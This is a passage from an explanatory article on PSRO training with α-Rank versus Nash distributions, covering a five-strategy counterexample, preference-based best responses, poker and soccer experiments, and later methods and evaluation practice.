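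In practice, training usually stops long before that point. *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey of the method by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), describes how new agents can then overfit. The equilibrium of a small pool reflects only the few strategies discovered so far, so an agent trained against it may learn little of use in the full game. The 2017 paper's remedy was to give every agent in the pool a minimum chance of being the opponent.

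Because Nash equilibria are hard to compute and to choose between outside two-player zero-sum games, Muller and colleagues used α-Rank in step 3.

### An unbeaten agent that training never finds

Their first result was that α-Rank and ordinary best responses don't fit together. Their example is a two-player zero-sum game with five strategies, called P, Q, R, S and X here. They leave the payoffs general, requiring only that some wins are large and X's wins are tiny. These values fit, with each cell giving the row strategy's payoff:

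| | vs P | vs Q | vs R | vs S | vs X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | −10 | 1 | 10 | −0.1 |
| Q | 10 | 0 | −100 | 1 | −0.1 |
| R | −1 | 100 | 0 | −10 | −0.1 |
| S | −10 | −1 | 10 | 0 | −0.1 |
| X | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

X beats everything, so it is the game's only sink component (the group that populations cannot leave through winning switches), and α-Rank with a large α gives it a score of 1. But PSRO with one population, starting from R, never finds it:

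1. The best response to R is S, which wins 10.
2. S beats R, so α-Rank puts all the weight on S. The best response to S is P.
3. P beats both R and S, so all the weight moves to P. The best response to P is Q.
4. P, Q, R and S beat one another in cycles, and their shares are 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Against this mixture R earns 38.7 on average, almost entirely from its huge win over Q, while X earns 0.1. The best response is R, which is already in the pool, so training stops.

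(Muller and colleagues give the shares as 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. These don't satisfy the balance equation for Q, but R is still the best response to them.)

Training fails because the ranking and the best response measure success differently. With a large α, α-Rank depends only on who beats whom, while a best response maximises the average payoff, so one enormous win outweighs four small ones. Training also fails this way when each player has a separate population.

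Training against a Nash distribution would have found X. No strategy in the pool earns more than 0 against the equilibrium mixture of P, Q, R and S, so X's payoff of 0.1 is the best available.

Conversely, PSRO with a Nash distribution can miss strategies that α-Rank scores above zero. In one of Muller and colleagues' examples, player 1 in Matching Pennies has a third option that loses a small amount whatever player 2 does. α-Rank gives it some weight because player 1 gains by switching to it when about to lose a whole point. Training against the Nash mixture never finds this option, but that doesn't matter if the goal is a player that is hard to beat.

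### Counting wins instead of adding up payoffs

Muller and colleagues' solution was to change what the new agent tries to achieve. A preference-based best response is the agent that beats the largest share of the pool, weighted by α-Rank's scores:

score of a new agent = sum of π(i) over every agent i in the pool that it beats.

Here π(i) is the share of the time that the evolutionary dynamics spend on agent i. In step 4 of the example, P beats R and S and scores 0.3. Q and R each score 0.4, and S scores 0.2. X beats all four and so gets the highest score, 1, and training adds it to the pool.

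With a separate population for each player, a new agent's score is the total share of the profiles in which it would earn its player more than the current agent does. If the pool's response graph has several sink components, each player trains one new agent per component. This makes the pool more varied, because each new agent has to do well in only one component.

The researchers proved three results about when this version of PSRO reaches a sink component of the full game:

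- With one population, the pool always ends up containing at least a cycle from the game's sink component, or the whole component if it is a single agent.
- With several populations, training can stop before it reaches any sink component.
- If the search considers only agents that are not yet in the pool and have a positive score, the pool ends up containing the whole of at least one sink component, with any number of players.

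The second result comes from a three-player game whose only sink component is a single profile. Reaching that profile requires player 1 to adopt option 3, but option 2 scores higher and is already in the pool, so the search returns option 2, adds nothing and stops. Under the rule in the third result, the search would have to skip option 2 and add option 3.

These guarantees assume that one can find the preference-based best response exactly. Standard reinforcement learning instead maximises average reward. Suppose one candidate wins 51% of its games against every opponent, and another wins 99% against opponents with 60% of the weight and 49% against the rest. The second has the higher average win rate, 79%, but the preference-based rule chooses the first.

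Muller and colleagues proved that a best response is also a preference-based best response in two kinds of two-player games with a single population. In the first, the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and the same agent always wins a given match-up. In the second, payoffs depend only on the difference between two skill levels. Games of the second kind have no cycles, so there is little reason to use α-Rank in them. Most real match-ups fall outside both kinds, because win rates lie between 0 and 100%.

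### The experiments with poker and soccer

The researchers first compared the two kinds of best response on randomly generated games with two to five players. They generated a million games for each combination of players and strategies. The largest games had five players with 30 strategies each, or 24.3 million profiles. The researchers then measured what share of the profiles in the pool's own sink components also belonged to a sink component of the full game. This share was usually above 95% or below 5%, so training tended to succeed or fail almost completely. Preference-based best responses consistently did better, although these games did not meet the conditions for a guarantee.

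In the poker experiments, they compared training distributions using ordinary best responses, which fail when combined with α-Rank in the five-strategy example. They measured how much players could gain in total by switching to their best replies, which is zero at a Nash equilibrium. In two-player Kuhn poker, α-Rank reduced this total about as fast as an exact Nash solver, and equal weights were slower. They didn't use an exact Nash solver with three to five players. In Kuhn poker with that many players, α-Rank was about as fast as projected replicator dynamics, the 2017 paper's approximate method. In three-player Leduc poker, α-Rank was the fastest, and equal weights came second for most of the training.

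This is good evidence that α-Rank's distributions can be useful for training, even towards a goal they weren't designed for. But the games were small enough for a computer to find exact best responses, and each curve averages only two runs.

The simulated soccer experiment was closer to training real agents. Thirty-two agents learned at the same time, playing half their matches against one another and half against the pool. After every billion learning steps, the three best joined the pool. The researchers trained one set of agents with α-Rank choosing the pool opponents and another with all pool opponents weighted equally, then had the best eight from each set play each other in teams of three. The agents trained with α-Rank were clearly better.

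However, α-Rank may not account for all of the improvement, because the two runs also differed in how agents were chosen for the pool. α-Rank helped decide which agents joined in its own run, while Nash averaging did this in the run with equal weights. The researchers also used an α-Rank distribution over the 16 finalists to show which side was better. They described the soccer results as preliminary.

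### What later methods use

Two years later, a team including some of the same researchers proposed a different distribution in *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (Marris, Muller and colleagues, 2021). They trained agents against correlated equilibria, in which a referee coordinates the players. Among these equilibria, they chose the one that spreads its probability most evenly. They proved that training ends at a correlated equilibrium of the full game, for any number of players and any payoffs.

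α-Rank did fairly well in their tests, which also used ordinary best responses:

- **Three-player Kuhn poker.** α-Rank led to agents that could support an equilibrium, but it was slow and hit the six-hour time limit.
- **A trading game.** Two players hold secret items, exchange one message each, and both earn a point if they then choose compatible trades. α-Rank unexpectedly performed well, while the other older methods made no progress.
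- **A bargaining game between a smuggler and a sheriff.** α-Rank found the equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

One likely reason that α-Rank did not become the usual choice is the amount of computation it needs. If five players have ten agents each and every player adds one, the payoff table grows from 100,000 profiles to 161,051, and α-Rank has to be recomputed on the larger table. Correlated equilibria need the same table, but Marris and colleagues could compute them with standard optimisation software. Preference-based best responses also require an unusual kind of training, whereas the 2021 method needs only average rewards.

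Recent work mostly uses Nash equilibria or rules that learn from regret, the amount a player could have gained by choosing differently. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) describes a Nash solver as the typical choice. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), a language model writes each new agent as a program designed to beat the pool's equilibrium mixture. Overfitting is a problem there too, since the equilibrium often puts most of its weight on the newest program, and the next program may then be good only against that one.

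No 2025 or 2026 method appears to use α-Rank as its main training distribution, although researchers still include it in comparisons. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to invent new rules for choosing the distribution, and tested them on 18 small games against α-Rank, Nash equilibria, equal weights and two other methods. The simpler of the two main rules gives weight to agents whose payoffs have exceeded the pool's average over time. Both rules were in the top three in every game, and they had the best result in 12.

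### Training and judging by the same measure

A developer who trains and judges agents with the same distribution can't easily tell whether the pool is good or the distribution suits it. *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2021) shows that comparing training methods this way can be misleading. Bighashdel and colleagues note that much of the earlier research on PSRO made such comparisons.

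The five-strategy game shows how large the effect can be. The pool of P, Q, R and S, which lacks only X, looks terrible when judged by the α-Rank mixture, because an opponent who plays R wins 38.7 on average. The same pool looks nearly perfect when judged by the Nash mixture, because the most an opponent can win is 0.1.

The 2021 paper recommends evaluating every training method with the same measure. It finds the mixture of the pool's agents that leaves players the least to gain by switching to any strategy in the full game, and uses that gain as the measure. For P, Q, R and S, this is the Nash mixture, with a possible gain of 0.1. The measure shows what the pool is capable of, however the developer trained it, but it is exact only in games small enough to search completely. In larger games, developers have to train new opponents to look for weaknesses, which gives only a lower bound on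 how much a player could gain.

Marris and colleagues took a similar precaution, judging each method by its own distribution and also judging all of them by the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. They point out that good training distributions can be a poor basis for evaluation, since some are random and others are designed to spread weight over many agents.

Li and colleagues used α-Rank for the final rankings in their study of sixteen game-search algorithms, but not for training. During training, they scored each candidate by its improvement over a standard algorithm, PUCT, as a fraction of the largest possible improvement. Candidates played against standard programs at first and then against earlier winners. The new algorithms therefore could not have come first merely by exploiting quirks of α-Rank.
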